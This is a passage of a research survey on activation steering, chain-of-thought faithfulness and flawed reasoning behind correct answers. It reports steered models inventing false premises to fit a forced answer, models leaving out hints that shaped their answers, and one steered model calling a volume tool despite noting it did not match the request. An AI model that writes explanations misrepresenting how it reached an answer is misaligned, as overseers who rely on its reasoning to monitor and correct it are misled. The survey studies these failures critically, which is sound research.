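The output layer of a model has a weight vector $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the product $w_v \cdot z$, where $z$ is the normalised activation. If $c$ is the token with the highest logit, USteer's confidence score is

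$$g(z) = \frac{(w_c \cdot z)^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

The score is high when the activation points in nearly the same direction as the weight vector of the top-ranked token. Researchers introduced an earlier version of it to recognise inputs unlike those a classifier was trained on. They later adapted it to detect errors in a language model's finished answers, a use that "Automatic detection and measurement" covers. USteer applies it inside the model:

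1. At a chosen layer, it normalises the activation $x$ and applies the output weights to find that layer's top-ranked token.
2. It calculates the gradient of $g$, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest.
3. It moves the activation a fixed distance $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x g}{\lVert \nabla_x g \rVert}$$

4. The next layer continues from the changed activation.

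USteer does this at the last three intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. It takes 12.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 12.5 for ordinary decoding and about 22 for the two methods with fixed directions.

### What the gradient rewards

The gradient with respect to the normalised activation is

$$\nabla_z g = \frac{2\,(w_c \cdot z)}{\lVert z \rVert^2}\left(w_c - \frac{w_c \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert^2}\,z\right)$$

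The bracket in the formula contains $w_c$ minus its component along $z$. The top logit is normally positive, so the update turns the activation toward $w_c$, the weight vector of the token that the layer already ranks first, whether or not that token is right. This follows from the formula and isn't one of the paper's experimental findings.

In a toy model with two tokens, let "74" have the weight vector $(1, 0)$ and "72" the vector $(0, 1)$. When the model is asked for the product of 12 and 6, the activation $(3, 2)$ gives logits of 3 and 2, so the wrong answer, "74", gets a probability of 73%. The gradient points along $(2, -3)$. Without normalisation, a step of length 0.5 in that direction changes the logits to 3.28 and 1.58 and raises the probability of "74" to 84%. If the two starting logits were swapped, a step of the same length along the new gradient would raise the probability of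 "72" by the same amount.

USteer could still correct an answer when an intermediate layer ranks the right token first but later layers would have replaced it, because strengthening that token early can preserve it. The changed activations also affect later tokens through attention. The same mechanisms can preserve a wrong token. Liu and colleagues caution that the method can be less effective when the model is confidently wrong, because steering may reinforce the error.

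According to the covariance formula in the theory section, raising confidence increases accuracy only while confidence and correctness are positively correlated. The paper tests this relationship with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct response above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the last three layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the confidence score's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.75 on GSM8K but only 0.51 to 0.52 on StrategyQA. Yet USteer improved accuracy more on StrategyQA. The larger gain may be due to chance, since there were only 229 questions, but the results give no sign that a score must predict correctness well for steering with it to improve accuracy.

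### How much accuracy improved

Liu and colleagues compared USteer with the other methods on two sets of commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA). The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and method | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary decoding | 50.9 ± 2.8 | 58.5 ± 6.6 | 34.2 ± 2.6 | 37.8 ± 5.9 |
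| DoLa | 51.2 ± 2.8 | 60.7 ± 6.3 | 36.4 ± 2.6 | 31.5 ± 5.5 |
| Inference-time intervention | 54.5 ± 2.9 | 59.4 ± 6.3 | 35.6 ± 2.5 | 37.8 ± 5.9 |
| TruthX | 53.1 ± 2.8 | 61.6 ± 6.3 | 34.9 ± 2.6 | 36.2 ± 5.9 |
| USteer | 54.1 ± 2.8 | 63.3 ± 6.1 | 36.2 ± 2.6 | 39.4 ± 5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, ordinary decoding | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 68.6 ± 6.1 | 79.9 ± 2.2 | 54.7 ± 6.1 |
| DoLa | 78.5 ± 2.3 | 66.8 ± 6.1 | 78.8 ± 2.2 | 54.7 ± 6.3 |
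| Inference-time intervention | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 68.1 ± 6.1 | 80.9 ± 2.1 | 57.1 ± 6.1 |
| TruthX | 78.6 ± 2.3 | 67.2 ± 6.1 | 80.1 ± 2.2 | 55.1 ± 6.1 |
| USteer | 79.2 ± 2.3 | 70.7 ± 5.9 | 81.0 ± 2.1 | 55.1 ± 6.3 |

USteer was the only method in the table that was more accurate than ordinary decoding in all eight comparisons. On GSM8K, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 34.19% to 36.24% (27 more correct answers out of 1,319), and the Qwen model's rose from 79.91% to 80.97% (14 more). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are too wide to claim statistical significance conclusively.

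Comparing the intervals is also an insensitive test, because both methods answered the same questions. A better test would compare how many answers changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong. For the Llama model, a net gain of 27 would be significant if fewer than about 190 answers changed in total, but the paper doesn't report that total. A further test with random sampling gives clearer evidence. In five runs at each of four temperatures, USteer raised the Llama model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 2 to 3 points, well beyond the variation between runs. Steering therefore probably helps this model on these 1,221 questions.

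Larger models also improve, but their gains tend to be smaller. Qwen-2.5-14B's gains ranged from 0.2 points on GSM8K to 3.1 on StrategyQA. The largest model, Qwen-3-32B, answered six more GSM8K questions correctly, raising its accuracy from 94.54% to 95.00%. It also answered five more correctly on CommonsenseQA and one more on StrategyQA, but didn't improve on AQuA. It had less room to improve, so its small gains don't show that steering becomes weaker with model size.

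Liu and colleagues point out that USteer helps most where the model is unsure. With USteer, the Llama model gained 2.6 points across all four tests and 14.4 points on the 5% of questions where it was least confident. This fits with steering toward confidence, but the other methods show the same pattern. TruthX, for example, gained 1.3 points overall and 9.8 on the least confident 5%. If most of the original answers in that group were wrong, almost any change would correct more answers than it spoiled.

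### The explanations behind the answers

The paper treats a response as hallucinated if its final answer is wrong. A program looks for a phrase such as "The answer is" and compares what follows with the answer key, so the steps before it don't affect the score. The appendices contain no count of flawed explanations, so the results don't show how many of the 27 additional GSM8K answers came with sound reasoning.

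One appendix compares two explanations. The question is why a woman who wanted a kitten and a puppy got only the puppy, and the right option is "one choice for pet". With ordinary decoding, the model chose "kennel" and explained that a kennel is a place for pets. With USteer, it chose the right option and explained that the woman "only had space for one pet". This reasoning is more relevant, as Liu and colleagues say, but neither the question nor the options mention space. The model invented the reason and stated it as fact, which is close to a false-positive solution under the definition used here.

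Steering also made the model more confident in its output. In the tests with random sampling, the average probability of the chosen tokens rose from 0.767 to 0.800 at the lowest temperature and from 0.675 to 0.719 at the highest. The paper doesn't report these averages separately for right and wrong answers. If confidence rises for both, low confidence becomes a less useful warning of the errors that remain.

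### Searching for a direction of correct reasoning

If a model's activations contain a signal of correct reasoning, steering along it might work better than steering toward confidence. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues tried this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (October 2026), using a model small enough to test thoroughly.

The ChainSearch task is based on the numbers round of the television game *Countdown*. The model gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, and has to reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number at most once. It writes out every operation and the numbers left afterwards, and writes "BACK" when it abandons an attempt. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it might try 6 × 75 = 450, go back, and then find 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425.

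This format allows each intermediate state to be labeled by whether the target is still reachable without going back. In a shortened puzzle with 2, 5 and 50 and a target of 252, the step 5 × 50 = 250 leaves the target reachable, while 5 + 50 = 55 doesn't. (The paper calls the 450 in the longer example a dead end, but 425 is still reachable, because 3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. This error may affect only the example.) A second label records whether the final answer is right.

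Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch, first on about 7 million exploratory traces and then on about 800,000 worked solutions. It solved 71% of the test problems. They then trained probes at different points in the trace to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The probes' AUROC was well above 0.5 early in the trace and reached about 0.94 by the end. The 0.94 probably overstates how well the probes can predict success in advance, because by then the model has usually written either a solution or a failed attempt.

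The researchers tested three kinds of steering vector. The first used the weights of a probe. The second used the difference between average activations in correct and incorrect cases, as in inference-time intervention. The third was trained to make valid final answers more probable while the model stayed fixed. They applied these vectors at different points in the trace, in different parts of the model and at different strengths, and compared each steered response with an unsteered response to the same problem.

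No method improved the results consistently. In the main test of attention heads, the most successful settings corrected 5 of 256 final answers, but they also spoiled 4 others with the difference of averages and 3 with the trained vector. Steering along the probe's direction at 22 heads corrected 3 answers and spoiled 7. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors did affect the model, changing the length of its traces and how often it backtracked.

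These tests could have missed a small benefit. A true gain of one percentage point would mean two or three more correct answers out of 256, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The search for the best steering strength was also limited. In the reported results of this search, each setting was tested on only 16 validation problems, and a model that solves 71% of problems would get only about five of those wrong. Still, so many settings failed that a large benefit from these vectors is unlikely.

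### Why a readable signal may not work as a control

A probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the target is still reachable and 0 if it isn't, and the second determines the next operation. A probe on the first number always predicts correctly whether the target is reachable. Changing that number from 0 to 1 makes the probe predict that the target is reachable, but the model still writes the same operation.

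Even when the model uses a signal, the signal can contain too little information to identify the right move. Six numbers form 15 pairs, so with four operations there are up to 60 possible first moves, and knowing that the current state is a dead end doesn't identify the right one. A fixed vector is the same for every puzzle, so it can't indicate whether the next step should be 10 × 50 or 9 × 12. Pushing a dead-end state toward "on track" could also be harmful if it makes the model less likely to go back.

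The best direction for detection can also differ from the best one for steering, as it did with inference-time intervention. A probe gives little weight to a part of the activation that varies for many unrelated reasons, even if the model relies on it heavily.

Nwadike and colleagues suggest that correctness may have a nonlinear structure that adding a vector can't control. That is possible, but their results don't establish it, because an unused or uninformative signal would produce the same failure. A poorly chosen direction is a less likely explanation, since their third method trained the vector directly on right answers. However, that training kept the model's original steps unchanged, while in the final test the model had to write new ones. Fixed vectors can control other things quite well, including which answer a model argues for, as the next section describes.

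### Comparing the two results

USteer appears to improve accuracy slightly, while the ChainSearch vectors don't. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

| | USteer | ChainSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1 to 32 billion parameters | 3 million parameters |
| Task | Short explanations of commonsense and mathematics questions | Arithmetic search with backtracking |
| Signal | Confidence in the next token | Correctness of the state or final answer |
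| Steering direction | Recalculated at each token and layer | Fixed before the test |
| Problems per test | 229 to 1,319 | 256 or 512 |

Liu and colleagues attribute USteer's advantage to recalculating the direction, arguing that a fixed one can't follow a changing chain of thought. Their results support this only weakly. With Qwen-2.5-3B on GSM8K, inference-time intervention, which uses fixed directions, produced one fewer correct answer than USteer. Fixed directions helped a little there, so they might have failed to help in ChainSearch because of the tiny model or the unusual task.

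An experiment could separate these explanations by swapping the methods, applying USteer's confidence gradient to the ChainSearch model and fixed correctness vectors to Llama and Qwen on GSM8K. If recalculating the direction matters most, the gradient should help on both tasks and the fixed vectors on neither. If model size or task matters more, both methods should help the larger models on GSM8K and neither should help on ChainSearch. Training ChainSearch models of several sizes would then distinguish the effect of size from that of task. The experiment would also need random vectors of the same length to check that the effect depends on the direction.

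A new steering experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones to detect a small gain. If steering changes 5% of answers and the true gain in accuracy is one percentage point, researchers need roughly 4,000 problems for an 80% chance of detecting it. The ChainSearch test set would be large enough, with 16,114 problems.

Experiments on hallucinated reasoning should measure how often correct answers come with unsound explanations, especially when steering has newly corrected the answer. ChainSearch is well suited to this because a program can check every operation and state. On GSM8K and the commonsense questions, people or a reliable scorer would have to check the steps.

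## Experiments that steer the answer: reasoning made to fit a conclusion

A fixed vector may change which answer a model gives without making its answers more correct. Several researchers have used such vectors to push a model toward a chosen answer and then examined the reasoning it wrote. The chain of thought often seemed to depend on the answer, even though the model wrote the answer last.

### An answer that is readable before the reasoning

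Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a description of how three things are ordered, whether an action is socially appropriate, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

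The researchers recorded the model's activations at that last colon, before it wrote any reasoning. They took 500 training questions per task, averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for those it answered "no":

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe predicts the answer to a new question by measuring how closely the activation aligns with $w$. An answer is pre-committed if a probe can predict it in this way before the reasoning begins.

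Cox and colleagues also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correctly answered questions and replaced the reasoning with three dots, or with a version that GPT-5 had minimally edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models, except in the third column, which gives an average.

| Task | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy gained from a chain of thought (points) | Answers changed by removing the reasoning (%) | Answers changed by opposing reasoning (%) |
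|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social questions | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

The probe seems to track what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is right. Gemma 2 2B was right on 77% of the anachronism questions, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.997. A probe that detected only the truth would have scored roughly 0.8, because it would have mispredicted the model's wrong answers.

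Cox and colleagues explain the lower scores on logical deduction by suggesting that the models work out those answers while writing. This explanation fits the contrast with anachronisms and social questions, where a chain of thought barely raised accuracy. It fits the differences between models on the logic task less well. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from its chain of thought and had the most predictable answers, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable ones. The small model was right on only 62% of these questions, so it may often have been guessing, and a probe can't predict a guess that depends on random sampling.

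Removing the reasoning changed few answers, but opposing reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms. A pre-committed answer therefore acts like a strong default that opposing reasoning can still change.

### Pushing the model toward the wrong answer

A readable signal may not influence the answer. To test whether it does, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it toward the opposite answer. At the layer where the probe worked best, they added $\alpha w$ to the activation at every token after the prompt, with strengths $\alpha$ of 2 to 20 in either direction. These are large changes, because even a strength of 1 moves the activation by the average difference between "yes" and "no" questions. At high strengths the models often produced text with no recognisable answer, and most tests ended before reaching 20.

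The push changed the answer in over half of the cases. A model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions would also change about half of its correct answers, so the researchers repeated the test with random vectors as a control. These had the same length as $w$ and were at right angles to it. They changed up to about half of the answers, but $w$ was more effective for every model and task. The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random vectors had less effect on them. The control questions included some that the model had originally answered wrongly. Those answers were probably easier to change, so the comparison may understate the effect of $w$.

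Cox and colleagues also applied the models' output step to the vector $w$ to see which words it made more probable. Many of the top tokens were meaningless fragments, but they included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for social questions. They conclude that the vector probably represents a general concept, such as implausibility, that determines the answer in context. A related study, *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, found in three model families that activations just after each option encode whether the model treats that option as correct.

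### What the steered models wrote

Take the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw". It is implausible because Messi plays soccer and free throws belong to basketball. A model steered toward "plausible" calls Messi a basketball player, and its conclusion follows from that false premise. Cox and colleagues sort such responses by whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. The grid below applies their scheme to variants of the Messi example.

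| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | Sound reasoning: "Messi is a soccer player. Free throws are part of basketball. The sentence is implausible." | Non-entailment: "Messi is a soccer player. Free throws are part of basketball. The sentence is plausible." |
| **At least one premise false** | Confabulation: "Messi is a basketball player. Free throws are part of basketball. The sentence is plausible." | Incoherent chain: "Messi is a tennis player. Free throws are part of basketball. The sentence is plausible." |

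The paper uses the word "hallucination" only for the incoherent chains, but all three unsound types count as hallucinated reasoning.

GPT-5-mini classified the responses in which steering had produced a wrong answer. The paper plots the rate of each type without listing the numbers, but it gives counts for 200 randomly chosen responses that GPT-5-mini judged twice.

| Type | First judgement | Second judgement |
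|---|---|---|
| Incoherent chain | 108 | 122 |
| Confabulation | 47 | 41 |
| Non-entailment | 40 | 35 |
| Sound reasoning | 5 | 2 |

About 78% of the responses contained a false premise by the first judgement, and 74% had a conclusion that didn't follow. The few "sound" labels must be mistakes, because true premises can't entail a wrong answer.

Incoherent chains became relatively more common as the steering got stronger, and they were always more common on logical deduction. The 54% in the first column therefore depends heavily on how many strongly steered responses the sample contains. Six randomly chosen examples in the paper fit this trend. Two confabulations came from a strength of 2, while two incoherent chains, one of which included the invented word "choyevness", came from strengths of 12 and 14.

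*Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* (2025), Cox's pilot study, found far fewer incoherent chains. It tested only Gemma 2 9B, and GPT-4 classified the chains for one of the study's four tasks, the sports questions. Of 69 responses, 34 were non-entailments and 31 were confabulations, leaving 4 in all other categories. A larger model, an easier task and a different judge could all have contributed to the difference.

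The judge, GPT-5-mini, gave the same label both times to 163 of the 200 responses, or 81.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.68 when calculated from the counts. These figures measure the judge's consistency, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels that would test its accuracy. Some cases are also hard to classify. In a question about golfers, a model wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel". The judge labeled this a false premise, but it could equally be an invalid inference from a true premise.

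### Did the models invent premises to support the answer?

The pilot study considers whether the confabulations occur because steering alters what a model recalls, so that it reasons properly from false information. If the vector made the model recall that Messi plays basketball, its chain of thought would accurately reflect how it reached its answer, even though the premise was false.

*Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* rejects this explanation mainly because the false premises fit the answer too well. A model that denied facts indiscriminately could make any sentence seem implausible, but making "LeBron James took a penalty kick" seem plausible requires premises that put the player and the action in the same sport. The steered model did this with many different sports, so the vector did not simply make it think of one sport. The post concludes that the model plans its reasoning to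 support a predetermined answer.

The model could have produced these examples without that much planning. In all three confabulations that the post prints, the model first gives the player's sport correctly and then makes a false claim about the action. One response calls De'Aaron Fox a basketball player and then describes a bicycle kick as "a common goal in basketball". After the first sentence, a push toward plausibility at each token would be enough to favour "basketball" again in the second. The Messi example differs because the false premise comes first, but the question has already mentioned the free throw. These responses show that steering can produce premises that fit a conclusion, but they don't show whether the model had a plan.

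### What follows for steering toward right answers

Cox and colleagues steered models only from right answers to wrong ones, so they did not test whether steering toward a right answer produces bad reasoning. Their rates can't be applied to that case, because a right answer, unlike a wrong one, can be reached by sound reasoning.

Suppose a model states that De'Aaron Fox plays soccer and wrongly concludes that "De'Aaron Fox scored a three-pointer" is implausible. Steering it toward "plausible" could lead to any of these responses:

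- It recalls that Fox plays basketball, which makes the reasoning sound.
- It still places Fox in soccer but answers "plausible", which is an incoherent chain.
- It claims that three-pointers are part of soccer, which is a confabulation.

All three would count equally as corrected answers. The experiments make the last two believable, but say nothing about how often they would occur. An experiment could measure this by starting with wrong answers, steering toward the right ones and classifying the new chains. (A practical guide has the additional problem of not knowing which answer is right. A vector that always pushes toward "yes" corrects some answers and spoils others.)

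A further limit is that the steering applied to every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer. Some non-entailments could therefore arise because the steering acted directly on the word "plausible", without affecting the reasoning before it. Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate the two effects, but Cox and colleagues leave that for later work. Confabulations are harder to explain this way because the false statement comes before the answer.

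### Reasoning models

All five models in the main experiments were ordinary instruction-following models. Cox and colleagues also tried GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. For this model, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models determine more of the answer during the chain of thought.

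Steering also worked on two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether these models call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. A probe predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token. They then built a steering vector from the same kind of difference between averages. At the strongest setting, this vector changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, test and direction, while a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none.

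Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because its architecture sends different tokens through different parts of the network, which calls for a different steering technique. Cox and colleagues' weak result on that model may therefore be due partly to its architecture rather than to its training as a reasoning model.

Two language-model judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the originals. The table combines results from both steered models and both tests, and includes only the changed decisions that both judges put in the same category.

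| Main change in the response | Pushed toward a tool call | Pushed away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, settings or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Mentioned an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Hedged more or wavered | 4 | 61 |
| Argued fluently without visible conflict | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool didn't match the request, then set the volume to 100. When the model was steered in the opposite direction, its reasoning about a request for a salon in Pleasanton turned to whether the city's name needed a state, and it concluded that the request was incomplete.

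The columns probably differ because the two decisions require different things. A tool call needs a reason and specific settings, which the model has to make up if the request doesn't supply them, while refraining only requires doubt. How much a steered model invents may therefore depend on the conclusion it has to support as well as on how strongly it is steered. These counts aren't rates of confabulation as the grid defines it, because the judges did not assess whether the decision followed from the invented details.

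### Evidence from unsteered models

Steering is artificial, but explanations can also misrepresent how an unsteered model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* recounts that the models changed their answers and wrote plausible reasoning for the new ones without mentioning the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on the chain for some tasks and not at all for others.

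Models can fit their reasoning to a conclusion even when experimenters add no bias. Cox and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models answered pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The models had systematic biases toward "yes" or "no" and justified the resulting answers in their reasoning. A model that answers "yes" to both questions has contradicted itself, so at least one of its arguments must be unsound.

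Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models hints and counted how often the models admitted using them. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives the rate as 25 to 39%, while Cox and colleagues put it below 20%. The two summaries may refer to different models or kinds of hint, but by either figure, most explanations left out a hint that had influenced the answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports that probes can detect such hint-driven reasoning from a model's activations, both before and after the model writes its chain of thought.

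Jo's own experiment used one question and no hint. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. One response that Jo describes in detail considered walking speed, weather and effort but never established where the car was. Telling the model that the car was in the driveway didn't help, and neither did letting it think at length. Thinking seemed to help in an early run only because a limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off many responses before they reached an answer.

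Jo also looked for the answer in the activations, using a language model trained to answer questions about them. Just before the recommendation, this model's answer was "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. It was also "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. This is weak evidence that the answer was settled before the reasoning, since much of the reasoning often came before the point of measurement. The tool was also sensitive to wording, and changing the question raised its success on a basic check from 2 in 16 to 11 in 16.

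### How far the evidence goes

Some researchers conclude that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation of the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. It argues that this trust is unwarranted without better ways to check the chains of thought.

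In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that tests like Lanham's measure whether the answer depends on the written chain alone, which is different from whether the chain reflects the model's reasoning. On an easy question, a model may work out the answer and the reasons together and then report both accurately. Changing the written reasons afterwards won't change the answer, even though the original explanation was accurate.

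The post illustrates this with a person who loses control of their voice and hears themselves say that everyone in France speaks Italian. When they regain control, they have to name the main language of Paris, and must choose between "Italian", which is consistent with what they just said, and "French", which is true. A model that gives the true answer after researchers insert a mistake into its reasoning fails the test for faithfulness, although most people would prefer that answer. Larger models did worse on Lanham's measure, and nostalgebraist attributes much of this to more questions being easy for them, a possibility that Lanham and colleagues also raised.

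This objection weakens the tests that edit the text, including the one with opposing reasoning by Cox and colleagues. Kang, Musker and colleagues, in *Schrödinger's CoT*, go further and argue that measuring a chain's effect on the answer alters that effect. The objection applies less directly to steering, because the steered model writes the false premise itself. However, steering disturbs the activations instead of the text, and unsteered models may rarely produce anything similar. The objection doesn't apply to Arcuschin's paired questions, which leave both text and activations alone. (The post's account of Turpin's experiment was also mistaken, as its author later acknowledged. It assumed that the reasoning stayed roughly the same while the answer changed.)

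Another objection is that leaving something out differs from misrepresenting it. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed to mention a hint counted as faithful by other measures. This objection bears on the results with hints, but not on the claim "Messi is a basketball player", which is false however the model reached its answer.

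The difficulty of the question may explain much of the disagreement. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, it compared how well a probe could predict the final answer with how well another language model could do so from the text. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe was accurate from the start while the text still read as undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the other model both started near chance and improved together.

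Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the two accuracies rose during the reasoning, so 0 means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning tracked its predictions less closely even on hard questions. They also found that passages in which a model backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially, so these passages seem to reflect real changes and not just a learned style.

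The written text can also influence the answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared steering a model's confidence with editing the sentence in which it proposes an answer. Adding a confidently worded proposal was better than moderate steering at making the model commit, but steering was better at reducing its commitment.

A chain of thought may be useful for safety monitoring even if it is incomplete. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examined whether chains contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. Checking an explanation for hallucinated reasoning is a different task, because a chain can reveal a lot about a model's behaviour and still contain false premises.

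Difficulty also affects how much guided search can improve answers. Where removing the reasoning changes almost no answers, as on the social questions, a scorer that selects better steps can improve the explanation but probably won't change the answer much. On problems that a model can only solve by writing out the steps, a better step may well lead to a better answer. Even then, the model may give a default answer that its steps don't support, as with the car wash, and a scorer that rates each step separately could approve the whole chain.

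## What people find when they read the reasoning

A person who reads a whole solution can catch mistakes that a scorer or an answer key misses. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators read solutions selected by four kinds of search. The searches found sound solutions more often as they generated more candidates, but kept returning right answers with flawed reasoning.

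### How the annotators worked

The solutions came from six open models: three general-purpose Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen math models with 1.5 to 72 billion. Ninety problems came from the 2022 to 2024 AIME competitions, 100 from MATH, and 100 from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. The table shows how the main comparison of search methods used them.

| Method | How it searches | Models | Problems |
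|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Writes N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score | Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | AIME |
| Weighted vote | Writes N complete solutions and returns the answer with the highest total score | Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | AIME |
| Diverse verifier tree search | Builds solutions step by step in separate branches | Llama 8B, Qwen 7B | MATH |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Builds solutions step by step, balancing high scores against less explored paths | Llama 8B, Qwen 7B | MATH |

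A 72-billion-parameter scorer rated the complete solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model guided the tree searches. In the pens problem, suppose three solutions ending in 62 score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and one ending in 64 scores 0.9. Best-of-N returns 64. The weighted vote returns 62 because its scores total 1.5, and the annotators would then read the solution that scored 0.6.

The annotators looked for four faults in solutions with a correct final answer:

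- a jump in reasoning, where essential steps are missing
- a logical error, such as an unjustified assumption, a contradiction or a misapplied theorem
- a calculation error
- a conceptual error, such as misreading the problem

They could disregard minor errors that didn't affect the final answer, and they accepted solutions in which the model corrected its own mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of correctly answered solutions that they still judged to be flawed:

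$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{flawed solutions with a right answer}}{\text{all solutions with a right answer}}$$

If $A$ is the ordinary accuracy and $r$ the false-positive rate, the accuracy after removing flawed solutions is $A(1-r)$. For example, if the accuracy is 40% and the false-positive rate is 25%, then 30% of all solutions are both correct and sound.

The paper reports no measure of agreement between annotators. That is a weakness, because people don't always agree on what counts as a flaw, and the rule about minor errors leaves a lot to the annotators' judgement.

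### Right answers that survive a mistake

One of the paper's examples starts from a continued fraction:

$$\sqrt[3]{2} = a + \cfrac{1}{b + \cfrac{1}{c + \cfrac{1}{d + \cdots}}}$$

The letters stand for positive whole numbers, and the task is to find $b$. Qwen 7B solved it as follows:

1. The cube root of 2 is about 1.25992, so $a = 1$.
2. Subtracting 1 and taking the reciprocal shows that $b$ is the whole-number part of $1/(\sqrt[3]{2} - 1)$.
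3. That expression equals $\sqrt[3]{4} + \sqrt[3]{2} + 1$.
4. The sum is about 3.31758, so $b = 3$.

The first three steps are right, but the sum in the fourth should be 3.84732. The answer is still correct because both sums have a whole-number part of 3. The mistake would have mattered if the problem had asked for $c$. The correct remainder, 0.84732, has a reciprocal of about 1.18, so $c = 1$, while the model's 0.31758 would give $c = 3$.

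This is a confabulation in the terms used here, because the conclusion follows from a false premise. The model introduced the number with "We know that". It then wrote that it would confirm the result by calculating the next term, but broke off at the statement that the process "repeats similarly". If this means that the terms repeat, it is also false, because only roots of quadratic equations have repeating continued fractions.

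The example also shows a difficulty in the annotation rules. The wrong decimal did not affect the final answer, so an annotator could have dismissed it as minor. Wang and colleagues reasonably counted it as a flaw, but a more lenient reader would have reported a lower rate of flaws from the same solutions.

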